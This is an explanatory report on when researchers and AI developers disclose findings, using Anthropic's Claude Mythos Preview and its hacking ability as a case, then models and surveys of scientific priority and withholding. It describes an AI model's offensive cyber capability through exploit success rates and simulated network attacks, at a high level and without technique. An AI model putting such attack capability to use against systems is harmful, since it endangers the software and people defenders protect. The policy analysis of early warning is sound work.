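# When researchers disclose their findings, and what that means for early warning of AI capabilities

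## From a finding to public knowledge: the dates that matter for early warning

The person, laboratory or company that makes a discovery decides who else hears of it before it becomes public, which can take days, months or sometimes years. Scholars of science have long studied that decision because it affects who gets the credit and how fast a field moves. It now concerns governments too, because a few companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and outsiders learn what those models can do mostly when the companies choose to announce it. Early warning means learning that a capability exists soon enough to act before others have it.

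Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, shows that a company can use a model for weeks before announcing it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which records the company's testing of the model, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Most outsiders who heard of it sooner did so because of an accidental data leak, which Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.

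During those weeks Mythos Preview was an internal model, one that its developer uses or tests but has not released to the public. Such a period is normal. The models behind the best-known chatbots each spent months as internal models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), which lists safety testing among the good reasons for the delay.

### Four dates

Four dates matter for early warning of a capability: when someone achieves it, when its developer recognises it, when outsiders learn of it, and when others can achieve it too.

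An achievement is harder to date for an AI model than for a theorem, which exists once the proof is complete. A developer first trains the model to predict enormous quantities of text, a stage called pretraining, and then trains it further to make it a useful assistant. A skill can appear at any point in this process. So 24 February is only a stand-in for the day Mythos Preview learned to hack. Some of the skill may have been there earlier, and some may have come with later versions. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

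Developers can recognize a capability well after achieving it, because they do not always know what they have built. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than from a deliberate effort to produce it, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's security researchers learned the extent of that skill by testing the model. Anthropic's previous best model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts; Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers described about a month of such testing before the announcement, so they probably recognized the capability around early March.

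For part of the 42 days, the researchers had not yet noticed their result and so could not have disclosed it. Only the remaining time could have been strategic delay, which means holding back a result because disclosing it immediately would help competitors. Treating the whole interval between achievement and announcement as deliberate therefore overstates how much secrecy there was.

Disclosure also has more than one date, because outsiders learn different things at different times. Anthropic gave the model to external testers, some of them in government, and used their results in the risk assessment it published on 7 April, so those testers were warned before the public. News readers knew on 26 March that a more capable model existed, but the detailed technical evidence came twelve days later.

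The date on which others have the same capability depends on which others are meant. AISI found that GPT-5.5, from the rival developer OpenAI, had also far exceeded the earlier trend in hacking ability. On a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. AISI reported success only for Mythos Preview on the simulation that no earlier model had completed, so whether OpenAI had the capability by then depends on the test used.

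Governments also worry more about criminals gaining a dangerous capability than about a second company gaining it. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and can remove the developer's safeguards. For a capability that criminals could misuse, the date that matters may be when an open-weight model first has it, or when somebody steals a model that does.

### Turning dates into warning time

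Four quantities follow from these dates.

- **Disclosure lag** is the time between a developer or researcher having a result and outsiders learning of it.
- **Spread lag** is the time between one developer having a capability and others having it too.
- **Warning time** is spread lag minus disclosure lag, or the time left to act once an observer knows.
- **Response time** is how long that observer needs to put a countermeasure in place.

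A warning is useful when

spread lag − disclosure lag > response time.

Both lags start from the date of achievement, so subtracting the disclosure lag from the spread lag gives the warning time, which runs from disclosure to spread. The two lags are still worth separating because different people control them. The developer largely sets the disclosure lag, while the spread lag depends on rivals' skill and computing power and on how well the developer guards its model. If the spread lag is fixed, each day the developer delays disclosure shortens the warning time by a day.

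A delay in disclosure can leave defenders too little time to patch. AISI has estimated that open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking ability by four to seven months, or about 122 to 213 days. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that estimate from a study by the ratings firm Moody's, which also found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit. If a developer keeps a hacking capability quiet for 42 days, as in the Mythos case, and the lag is four months, defenders have 80 days before open-weight models catch up, a week less than the median patching time. If the lag is seven months, they have 171 days, 84 more than the median. With immediate disclosure, even the four-month lag would leave them 35 days to spare.

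The inputs are rough and could be off in either direction. A median of 87 days means that half the flaws are still open on day 87, so a defender who wants nearly all of them closed needs longer. The 87 days are also counted from the disclosure of a particular flaw, whereas news of a capability arrives before anyone knows which flaws it will expose. But IT Brew's *By the numbers* gave a median of only 43 days from a different dataset, compiled by the telecoms company Verizon, and at that speed the defender succeeds even in the four-month case. And if AISI counted its four to seven months from the day the frontier model became known, rather than the day it existed, the 42 days should not be subtracted at all.

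Warning time can also be negative. If someone steals a copy of an internal model before outsiders know it exists, the capability spreads before it is disclosed, and even an immediate response to the disclosure would be too late to prevent that.

The closest existing idea is the "adaptation buffer", which the policy researcher Toner described in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* as the window between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available. Toner argues that trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce for ever will fail, because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls quickly even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. Toner therefore recommends using the time before the capability spreads, which could mean toughening infrastructure, monitoring disease or stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation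 to Advanced AI* (2024) also called for more work on adaptation to complement controls on the models themselves.

Toner's buffer is a period in which people already know what is coming. AI Frontiers borrowed the phrase for the months between a capability's appearance inside a company and its public release. Those months are disclosure lag, rather than a buffer, for anyone who has not been told about the capability.

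### Who needs the warning, and what they can do with it

Governments have the widest choice of responses. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) lists them for a proposed early-warning system, designed with the help of interviews with 66 experts. A government that learns of a dangerous capability can test whether other models of similar scale have it. It can harden power grids and other infrastructure, press synthetic DNA companies to screen orders, warn allies, or require the developer to guard the model against theft.

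A government can have the list and still not be ready to use it. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) traces what the US government did after the April announcement. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, and at the end of June it lifted both restrictions. About two months of warning time had passed before the first of these steps. Response time includes the time governments spend deciding what to do, which they can shorten in advance.

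Leicht and Phillips-Robins also thought Mythos was an easy case. A few weeks' head start may have been enough for the companies that patch important software, but vaccines, pathogen surveillance and stockpiles take far longer. A disclosure lag that does little harm in computer security could therefore take up most of the useful time in biology. They also worried that a developer which expects a crackdown may hesitate to tell the government anything. If they are right, a clumsy response to one warning lengthens the disclosure lag before the next.

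Rival developers can use a warning to check their own models for the same skill, restrict who may use them, tighten security or hold back a release. But warning them has a drawback, because news that something can be done helps anyone trying to do it. A public announcement can end the disclosure lag and shorten the spread lag at the same time. O'Brien and colleagues designed their proposal around this problem. They argued that countermeasures work only if hostile actors either do not yet know that the capability is available or cannot get hold of a model that has it. They therefore wanted reports to go privately to a coordinator, ideally in government, who would pass the serious ones to the people able to respond before the public heard. Computer security has a similar custom, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's owner before making it public.

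Those owners have the most concrete job of any defenders. Many widely used programs are open source, and their maintainers, often volunteers, must check each reported flaw and write a repair. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws first. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's late-May update on that effort, put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. By that figure, maintainers would comfortably meet the warning condition.

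The average is misleading because it can include only flaws that have already been patched. As of the same update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that its count missed repairs made without a public notice. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported in November that an outside analysis of Anthropic's published records had still found only 217 fixes after seven months, against 37,966 claimed findings.

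People had yet to check most of the findings in the larger number, so it is not a fair denominator. But the same analysis counted 5,276 validated, distinct flaws, and 217 is still only about 4 percent of those. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, had examined 34 of the 45 reports sent to him and judged that 19 described no vulnerability. One flaw may take two weeks to repair, but when thousands arrive together, response time depends on how long the available people need to work through the queue. A few more weeks of notice would not have changed the outcome much for defenders in that position.

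### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about why people disclose findings when they do comes from academic science. The central concept there is priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first. A scientist has been scooped when a rival publishes the discovery first. Scientists can claim priority without waiting for a journal by posting a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. They must also decide what to do with an intermediate result, which solves part of a problem and would help rivals solve the rest.

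Surveys of what scientists share, when and why depend on candid answers. Publication records give firm dates, but only for work that researchers eventually published. Game-theoretic models predict what a researcher who wants credit would do, and their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions about rivals and rewards.

The AI cases come from dated company announcements, and companies have different incentives from academic researchers. A frontier developer also wants credit, but it sells products and can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. AI Frontiers considered this a strong reason to keep the best models away from competitors. Geneticists with unpublished results seldom face a comparable choice. A pattern found among geneticists or mathematicians is therefore a reason to look for it among AI developers, but relying on it there requires separate evidence. That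 evidence is thin because the company usually controls both dates used to measure the disclosure lag. Anthropic published the date its staff began using Mythos Preview, but when a developer gives only the announcement date, outsiders cannot calculate the lag.

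## How the race to be first speeds up publication

Scientists who have just made a discovery can usually improve their paper by waiting. Another month gives them time to repeat the experiment, close a gap in the argument or answer an objection reviewers are bound to raise, but a rival may publish the same discovery in that month and take priority. From 1856 Charles Darwin was torn between writing a complete account of natural selection and quickly publishing a short one. Then in 1858 he learned from a parcel sent by Alfred Russel Wallace that Wallace had reached much the same theory, and he settled for the short account.

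In *Researcher's Dilemma* (2015), published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2017, the economists Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti use Darwin's case to introduce a mathematical model of this choice. The model covers people who want to publish and are only deciding when, so it explains the part of the disclosure lag spent improving a result, but not any time spent hiding one.

### When to stop improving and publish

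In the model, two researchers have breakthroughs on the same problem at different, random times. Each chooses how long to develop the breakthrough in secret before disclosing it, and neither can see whether the other has started. The first to disclose gets the whole reward.

The simplest version has a constant risk of losing. Let V(m) be the value of publishing first after m months of development, and let λ be the monthly risk that the rival publishes. The chance of still being ahead after m months is e^(−λm), so a researcher who plans to publish at month m can expect

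e^(−λm) × V(m).

Waiting slightly longer adds value at the rate V′(m), the speed at which the project is improving. It also puts the whole project at risk, which costs λV(m). Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so the best moment to publish is when

V′(m) / V(m) = λ.

A researcher should publish once the project's monthly percentage growth in value has fallen to the monthly risk that a rival publishes first. A project whose value is still growing by 8 percent a month is worth holding if that risk is 5 percent, but not if it is 10 percent.

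Suppose value grows as the square root of time, so that early checks add a lot and later ones add less. Proportional growth after m months is then 1/(2m), and the researcher publishes after 1/(2λ) months. A monthly risk λ of 5 percent gives a wait of 10 months, and a risk of 25 percent gives 2 months. Work published at two months has only about 45 percent of the value it would have had at ten. The rival publishes first about 39 percent of the time in both cases, because the higher monthly risk cancels out the shorter wait.

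That 25 percent could come from one very productive rival or from five who each pose a 5 percent risk, since each extra competitor adds to the risk. But the first credible rival makes the most difference. Under the square-root formula, a researcher with no rivals would wait forever, so a realistic version must also make late rewards worth less than early ones, as Bobtcheff and colleagues do. If the reward shrinks by 1 percent with each month of delay, a researcher without rivals waits 50 months. A 5 percent risk cuts the wait to about 8 months, and a 25 percent risk cuts it to about 2. How long a result stays unpublished may therefore depend mostly on whether the researcher believes anyone else is close to the same result.

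Few real races leave the loser with nothing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, gave the second team a share of the reward in their own model, and found that researchers develop their work for longer when the gap between first and second prize is smaller. A variant of the square-root example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a beaten researcher publishes immediately and receives a fraction s of what the work would have earned in first place. Waiting now endangers only the remaining 1 − s, and the rule becomes

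V′(m) / V(m) = λ(1 − s).

If the runner-up gets half the credit, the wait before publishing doubles, from 10 months to 20 when the risk of being scooped is lower and from 2 months to 4 when it is higher. Giving runners-up more credit therefore improves papers but delays their publication.

All of this assumes that researchers know their idea is sound. If they are unsure, a rival who has not acted may have looked into the idea and given up. *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, shows that competitors who cannot see each other's evidence commit later because they want more evidence for an idea that nobody else seems to be pursuing.

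### Evidence from protein structures

Hill and Stein also let the researchers in their model choose which projects to enter. Important projects attract more researchers, so each team faces a higher risk of losing the race and spends less time on its work. This matters for early warning because the model predicts that the most important results will come out soonest and have the lowest quality.

Hill and Stein tested this in structural biology because outsiders can tell how long a project took, whether anyone else was working on it and how well the team did it. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. It also groups near-identical proteins together, which reveals races between teams. Hill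 and Stein scored each structure's quality by combining three of the archive's measures: how detailed the data is, how well the structure fits data that the team set aside for testing, and how many of its angles are chemically implausible.

They also had to estimate how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, so they predicted how often other scientists would cite the first paper on that structure. They used only facts available in advance, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, but structures at the 90th percentile of predicted potential still differed clearly from those at the 10th.

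High-potential structures were about 4 percentage points more likely than low-potential ones to be the subject of a race, an increase of about 60 percent from a base of around 6 percent. Teams finished them more than two months faster than low-potential structures, which typically took 1.8 years. The quality of the high-potential structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly enough to move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

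Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins had worse structures because they were harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size barely changed the results. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible rather than to win credit. Only 19 percent of these groups' structures led to a published paper, against 83 percent for other labs. If difficulty explained the pattern, these groups should have shown it too, but they spent slightly longer on important proteins and their quality fell much less. Using these groups as the baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made other labs finish high-potential structures over four months faster than low-potential ones, with quality 0.4 standard deviations lower.

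The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed. The archive does not record how long a team spent growing protein crystals, which can be the longest step. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same senior scientist, a quality gap of about half a standard deviation remained, but the time gap shrank to about six weeks, which could be due to chance.

A survey experiment gives more direct evidence that competition speeds up publication. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results, and randomly told them either that a competing team almost certainly existed or that one was very unlikely. Those told to expect a competitor planned slightly fewer checks and expected to submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers across ten fields, competition shortened the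 planned time in every field. The projects were imaginary, and fewer than one in ten of the researchers contacted replied, but random assignment means the results can't be explained by differences between important projects and others.

The structural-genomics groups deposited their structures sooner than the competing labs at every level of potential, by over a year on average. They often released a structure without writing a paper, while other labs typically waited until they had a draft. Their proteins were somewhat simpler, but adjusting for size hardly changed the difference. So scientists who want credit publish sooner when they have rivals than when they don't, but a team with a duty to release its results can be faster still.

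Rushed work can still be useful as a warning. A rough structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, even if designing a drug requires a better one. Later teams made up about three-quarters of the quality loss that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that those improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

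### What scientists fear and what they lose

How much researchers should rush to beat a rival depends on how much they lose by publishing second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss in 1,611 races from the same archive. They counted only races in which the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. Both teams had finished the work, so later differences in their outcomes mostly reflect the order in which they published.

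The scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. But they were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published at all, and they received 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas they would have received none if the race were winner-take-all.

Scientists expect being scooped to be much worse than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists (822 according to the published paper, 877 according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), an article from Hill's business school). On average, respondents put the risk of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, but the rate in the archive was 3 percent. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner.

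The gap between 27 and 3 percent overstates the error somewhat. The survey described a very promising project, and for comparable projects in the archive the risk was 8 percent. The biologists may also have had in mind rivals whose work would overlap with theirs, but not closely enough for Hill and Stein to count. And the low figure comes from a field in which everybody is already hurrying, so a team that slowed down might face a higher risk. Still, the difference is large when the risk is multiplied by the size of the loss. The expected loss is about 16 percent of a paper's citations based on the survey, and about 1 percent based on the comparable projects.

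Researchers act on the risks they perceive, so an exaggerated fear of being beaten to publication shortens the disclosure lag. In the earlier square-root project, with a monthly risk of 5 percent, a researcher who expects a runner-up to get 41 percent of the winner's citations, as the biologists did, publishes after about 17 months. One who knows that the figure is nearer 79 percent waits about 48 months. Hill and Stein suggest that better information might ease scientists' worries. It might also make them publish later, which would improve the quality of the work but delay early warning.

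Well-known labs also have less reason to rush, because they can count on attention even if they publish second. A well-known lab that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of their combined citations, while a little-known lab that published first received only 46 percent, leaving the majority to its better-known rival.

Losing a race can also delay what the loser publishes. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's appeared. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams scooped after depositing. This is partly because slow teams are more likely to be scooped before they deposit. But these teams also added more proteins to their papers, shifted their focus from the protein's shape to its function, and used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Measuring the spread lag from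 one publication to the next would therefore overestimate it, since the second team had already collected its data when the first one published.

### Applying the model to AI developers

None of this evidence comes from AI companies, and the ten fields in the wider survey did not include computer science. But Bobtcheff and colleagues intended their model to cover businesses. Their examples include a software company deciding whether to launch a product or keep removing bugs, and a drug company running further tests on a molecule it has kept secret. Whether AI developers behave like the biologists depends on three conditions that Hill and Stein set out for other fields.

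Researchers crowd into the same projects only if they broadly agree in advance on which ones are valuable. AI developers often do agree, since they compare their models on many of the same benchmarks and pursue many of the same customers. But there is no such agreement about capabilities that nobody was aiming for, such as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill, so a race to produce that skill cannot explain when Anthropic found it.

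For the race to speed up publication, developers must also lose a lot by coming second. A developer that announces a capability first may gain publicity, customers and recruits, but a rival with an equally good product can still sell it a month later. If reputation works as it does in biology, famous companies will lose less by coming second than unknown ones will.

The last condition is that extra time steadily improves the work. This probably holds for the period between training a model and announcing it, much of which goes into testing and safeguards. A hurried developer would likely cut some of that work. In structural biology, rushing leads to a less precise structure, but in AI it may lead a developer to release a model whose abilities and dangers it has only partly measured.

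Where being first in public wins credit or customers, we should expect important AI results to be announced early, after only rough checks. A government could reasonably start its own tests when a capability is first announced, without relying on the developer's account of what the model can and cannot do. It should be more careful about inferring the pace of research from the number of announcements. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that stronger competition makes researchers disclose sooner, so a rise in patents per dollar of research can exaggerate the rise in productivity. A rise in model releases could likewise exaggerate how much research has sped up.

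Bobtcheff and colleagues also analysed a race between a researcher who has frequent breakthroughs and one who has them rarely. The more productive researcher lets ideas mature for longer before publishing, because the opponent poses less of a threat, while the less productive one has to rush. By the same reasoning, an AI developer far ahead of its rivals has the least reason to hurry, although it is the most likely to have a capability that nobody else has.

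The prediction of early publication breaks down when a result is valuable in private. In both models a researcher earns nothing until the work is public. An AI developer already benefits from using an unreleased model itself, and may lose some of that advantage once it announces the model. Suppose private use is worth u a month and this benefit ends when anyone announces the result. The developer then publishes when

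(V′(m) + u) / V(m) = λ.

Once the work is finished and further checking adds nothing, a researcher under the original rule publishes immediately if there is any risk of losing the race. Under the new rule, a developer facing a 5 percent monthly risk of losing keeps the result private as long as a month's use is worth more than 5 percent of the value of announcing first. If announcing first would be worth $100 million, the developer stays silent as long as private use is worth more than $5 million a month.

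A company may also keep some of the private benefit after a rival's announcement, since a model that speeds up its research still does so after another company reveals a similar one. If so, the company loses less by being second, and fear of a rival gives it even less reason to announce early. It could therefore rush to release a chatbot, which earns money only once customers can use it, but say nothing for years about a training method that improves all its models.

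## Why partial results are held back

A training method that improves every later model can be an intermediate result. The stopping rule for finished results does not cover this case, because under that rule the race ends once somebody publishes. If stages of the race remain, a team that publishes gains credit but gives up its head start.

### The choice after the first stage

Suppose a team has solved the first stage of a two-stage problem. It can publish now or wait until it has solved the second stage. Let c be the credit for the partial result, and r the chance that the team still gets that credit later if it waits. Let V be the value of the final prize, p the team's chance of winning it if it waits, and q its chance if it publishes now.

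Publishing is worth c + qV on average, and silence is worth rc + pV. The team should therefore publish when

c(1 − r) > (p − q)V.

The left side is the credit the team can expect to lose by waiting, and the right side is how much of the final prize it can expect to lose by helping its rivals. The inequality is only an illustration, but it makes the published models easier to compare.

Suppose a partial result is worth 2 units of credit (c = 2), and a team that waits can expect to keep 80% of that (r = 0.8). Its chance of reaching the final result first is 70% if it waits (p = 0.7) and 50% if it publishes (q = 0.5). If the final result is worth V, waiting lowers the team's expected credit by 0.4 and publishing lowers it by 0.2V, so the team publishes only if V is below 2. The final result would then have to be worth less than the partial one, which is rarely true of problems that people race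 to solve. If V is 10, the team can expect 8.6 units of credit from waiting and only 7 from publishing.

A close rival gives the team more reason to publish. If r falls to 0.2 because somebody else is about to solve the first stage, the team publishes whenever V is below 8. The gap between p and q would probably shrink too, since the rival would soon have the partial result anyway. A team that believes it is far ahead has the most reason to withhold the result, because it has little credit at risk and a large lead to protect.

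### When credit is enough

Some philosophers of science have argued that researchers who care about credit will withhold a result until they have got every possible paper out of it. Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, proves that this need not happen. In Heesen's model, several scientists work through the stages of a project in order, each at their own average speed. Whoever completes a stage can either publish it, which earns the credit and lets everyone start on the next stage, or keep it secret and move on alone. A scientist who keeps a stage secret can claim the credit later, but loses it if somebody else publishes that stage first.

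If two teams are equally fast and the two stages are equally hard, a team that hides its first-stage result has an even chance of finishing the second stage before its rival finishes the first, so r is 1/2. If the rival catches up, the rival publishes and both teams start the second stage level. The silent team wins the final prize three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if it had published. The inequality becomes c/2 > V/4, so publishing is better unless the final prize is worth more than twice the partial credit. If the two stages earn equal credit, publishing is clearly better.

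Heesen shows that the same holds for any number of scientists and stages, whatever the scientists' speeds, provided each stage earns credit in proportion to its difficulty or earlier stages earn more than that. Publishing everything is then an equilibrium, meaning no scientist can gain by changing strategy alone. When scientists cannot see each other's unpublished results, it is also the only equilibrium, so a field with those rewards could not get stuck with everyone hiding results because everyone else does. According to Heesen, Boyer reached a similar conclusion in 2014 with a simpler model of two equally productive scientists.

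Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, calculate how far credit can depart from that proportion before researchers stop sharing. When the stages come in a fixed order and some researchers are faster than others at everything, the limit depends on the best researcher's share of the field's total ability. If ten labs are equally good, an early stage needs only a tenth of its proportional credit for sharing to be stable, but if one lab has 70 percent of the ability, the stage needs 70 percent of that credit. In an example from Heesen, both stages earn equal credit but the second goes 50 percent faster. The leading scientist then does better by hiding the first stage if they are at least twice as fast as the other scientist.

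In all these models, evenly matched rivals tend to share, but a clear leader may not, and researchers hide their progress if all the credit goes to whoever finishes. Banerjee and colleagues show that this secrecy can lengthen a project by a factor that grows with the number of researchers. Suppose ten equal labs face 20 stages, each taking one lab a month on average. They finish in about two months if they publish every stage, but if they all work in secret, even the first to finish will usually need more than a year.

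Researchers also have to trust that others will credit them. Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, in *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers*, model a scientist who is deciding whether to present unfinished work at a conference. The full prize is W, and the scientist has solved a fraction σ of the problem. Presenting pays when

(1 − x)σWC + λτ > λ(1 − σC)δW.

Here x is the scientist's chance of winning without presenting, and C is the chance of getting credit if someone else wins. With probability λ, the audience includes someone who has a complementary piece of the solution. That person gives feedback worth τ but also lowers the scientist's chance of winning by δ. If credit is certain, such a person is certain to be present, and feedback is worthless, the condition reduces to the simpler inequality, with σW as the partial credit, (1 − σ)W as the final prize,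 and both r and p equal to x.

The chance of credit depends on how many people work on the problem. When only two do, nobody else can check whether the winner used the loser's idea, and in the model the winner never admits it. The chance of credit is then zero, so presenting is worthwhile only if the feedback is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Haeussler and colleagues had conferences in mind, but a dated preprint should make it much harder for a rival to deny having seen the work.

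### When rivals can give up

In Heesen's model, everyone knows that the problem can be solved and keeps working until someone finishes. Song and Zhao drop both assumptions in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018). In their model, two firms work on a first stage that may be impossible. Each pays a running cost while it tries, can quit at any time, and cannot see whether the other has succeeded or quit.

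The firms end up following a timetable with two deadlines. A firm that solves the first stage before the first deadline publishes immediately. If it solves the first stage between the deadlines, it hides the solution and carries on to the second stage alone. If it hasn't solved the first stage by the second deadline, it quits.

A firm has more reason to hide a success late in the race, because failure makes both firms doubt that the first stage can be solved. Suppose they start with even odds, and each would succeed at a rate of 10 percent a month if success were possible. If both are publishing any success, then after ten months without an announcement each firm puts the chance that the stage is solvable at only 12 percent. A firm that finally succeeds when its rival is close to quitting can say nothing, wait for the rival to leave and take both rewards. In the simple inequality, r is then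 almost 1, so the firm has nothing to gain by publishing and even a small final prize justifies silence. Early in the race, the rival will keep trying for a long time, so a firm that waits could easily lose the credit.

Song and Zhao assume that the first stage earns a larger reward relative to its difficulty than the second. Under that assumption, both firms in Heesen's model would always publish, so generous partial credit is not enough to ensure publication once competitors can be discouraged. A silent firm also loses less in Song and Zhao's model if its rival announces the first stage. If it already has the solution, it still gets half the reward, whereas in Heesen's model it gets nothing.

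Bobtcheff and colleagues predicted the opposite order, with researchers first holding a result and later publishing it, because results in their model improve with time. In Song and Zhao's model, a solution is worth the same whenever it arrives. The order to expect from an AI developer depends on whether it is still improving a result or already using it for the next step. If Song and Zhao's reasoning applies, a breakthrough that comes after others have begun to abandon an approach is especially likely to stay secret, and outsiders will be least prepared for it.

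Publishing partial results can also change who works on a problem. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) model scientists who choose whether to join a problem, and find that open publication can slow its solution. Some researchers may work on a problem only because they hope to get all the credit for solving it. Once others have published the easy stages, the remaining credit may not justify the effort.

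In one of their examples, a strong researcher called Alice and a weaker one called Bob compete for a prize worth 20, and Bob's expected gain after costs is only 1. If someone had already published an easy first step and claimed 4 of the 20, nearly all of the work would remain. Bob would then expect a small loss and stay out, and Alice, working alone, would take 50% longer on average to solve the problem. The example contradicts the assumption that publishing always speeds up the field, which holds only if nobody leaves, but it is consistent with what Heesen and Banerjee and colleagues say about whether researchers will publish. For early warning, this means that a partial result that discourages some competitors could lengthen the spread lag.

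### How often researchers keep results to themselves

In the largest survey, *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*, Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018) asked 7,103 faculty members in nine fields whether they had disclosed results before publication, and just over 67 percent had. Their main motives were to get feedback, claim credit and attract collaborators. But some withheld crucial results from their public talks, so a talk may leave out the part that would help a rival most.

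Much of this disclosure comes late. According to Georgia Tech's *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag*, a summary from the research team's own university, fewer than 7 percent disclosed at the concept stage. About 40 percent typically waited until they were sure a result was valid, but disclosed it before submitting a paper. The 67 percent are researchers who had disclosed results before publication in at least one study, according to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*, so they may have kept many other results private.

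Computer scientists were the least open, at 43 percent, followed by engineers at about 56 percent. Mathematicians were the most open, at 78 percent. Thursby and colleagues related 70 percent of the variation between fields to respondents' beliefs about norms, competition and commercial value. This is a correlation, and working in a secretive field may lead researchers to see it as more competitive. Computer scientists also publish much of their work at conferences, which are often faster than journals, so their low rate of early disclosure doesn't necessarily mean a long disclosure lag.

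Another survey suggests the same thing. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports on 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences, with a comparison group in computer science and chemical engineering. Among the life scientists, 23 percent had asked for information, data, materials or programming and been refused. But according to LabOnline's *Secret science business*, they were less likely than the comparison group to say they had refused someone else.

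Competition seems to reduce sharing within a field as well. Haeussler and colleagues surveyed 1,173 biologists in Germany and the UK about answering a colleague's request for data or materials and about presenting unpublished results in public. Those who thought competition in their field was tougher were less willing to do either. Those who thought patents mattered for their reputation were also less willing, especially to present results in public.

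The effect of other factors depended on whether scientists were answering a private request or presenting in public. An earlier version of the work, *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2009), gives the gain from refusing a request as (z − q)W when the other scientist is not sharing either. Here z is the chance of winning if both refuse, q the chance after sharing alone, and W the prize. This is the right side of the simple inequality. No public credit offsets it when data are shared privately, so the only reason to help is that the other scientist may return the favour. Consistent with this, surveyed scientists without tenure, who might soon leave the field, were less willing to answer requests but no less willing to present in public. Members of large teams were more willing to answer requests and less willing to present,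 perhaps because they could get feedback from nearby colleagues. The survey measured only stated willingness, however, and biologists may share less when they are actually competing.

Geneticists have given the most direct account of why they withhold results. *Sharing in Science* (American Scientist, 2002) reports a survey of 1,820 geneticists. About 30 percent had withheld results from other academics before publication at least once in three years. Of those, 75 percent said protecting their students was a very important reason, 67 percent said the same about protecting their own ability to publish, and only 21 percent about agreements with industry. Nearly all the geneticists surveyed believed that scientists should share results freely, yet 51 percent also agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority.

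Their caution had some basis, since 35 percent of the geneticists who had shared unpublished work said a rival had scooped them. But 52 percent said sharing had led to collaborations and new publications. By contrast, *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* cites a survey by the preprint server bioRxiv in which only about 2 percent of respondents said they had lost priority or their choice of journal by posting a preprint. The two surveys differed in their respondents and questions, and researchers who fear being scooped may never post a preprint. Even so, sharing a finished paper with a public date is probably much safer than describing a half-finished result to a colleague.

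Researchers sometimes withhold data or materials even after publishing. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported on a related survey of 1,240 geneticists, in which 47 percent of those who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published finding had been refused at least once in three years. Only 12 percent admitted refusing a request. The gap may arise because a few people turned down many requests, or because some were reluctant to admit refusing. These refusals lengthen the spread lag rather than the disclosure lag, since the discovery is public but few can reproduce it.

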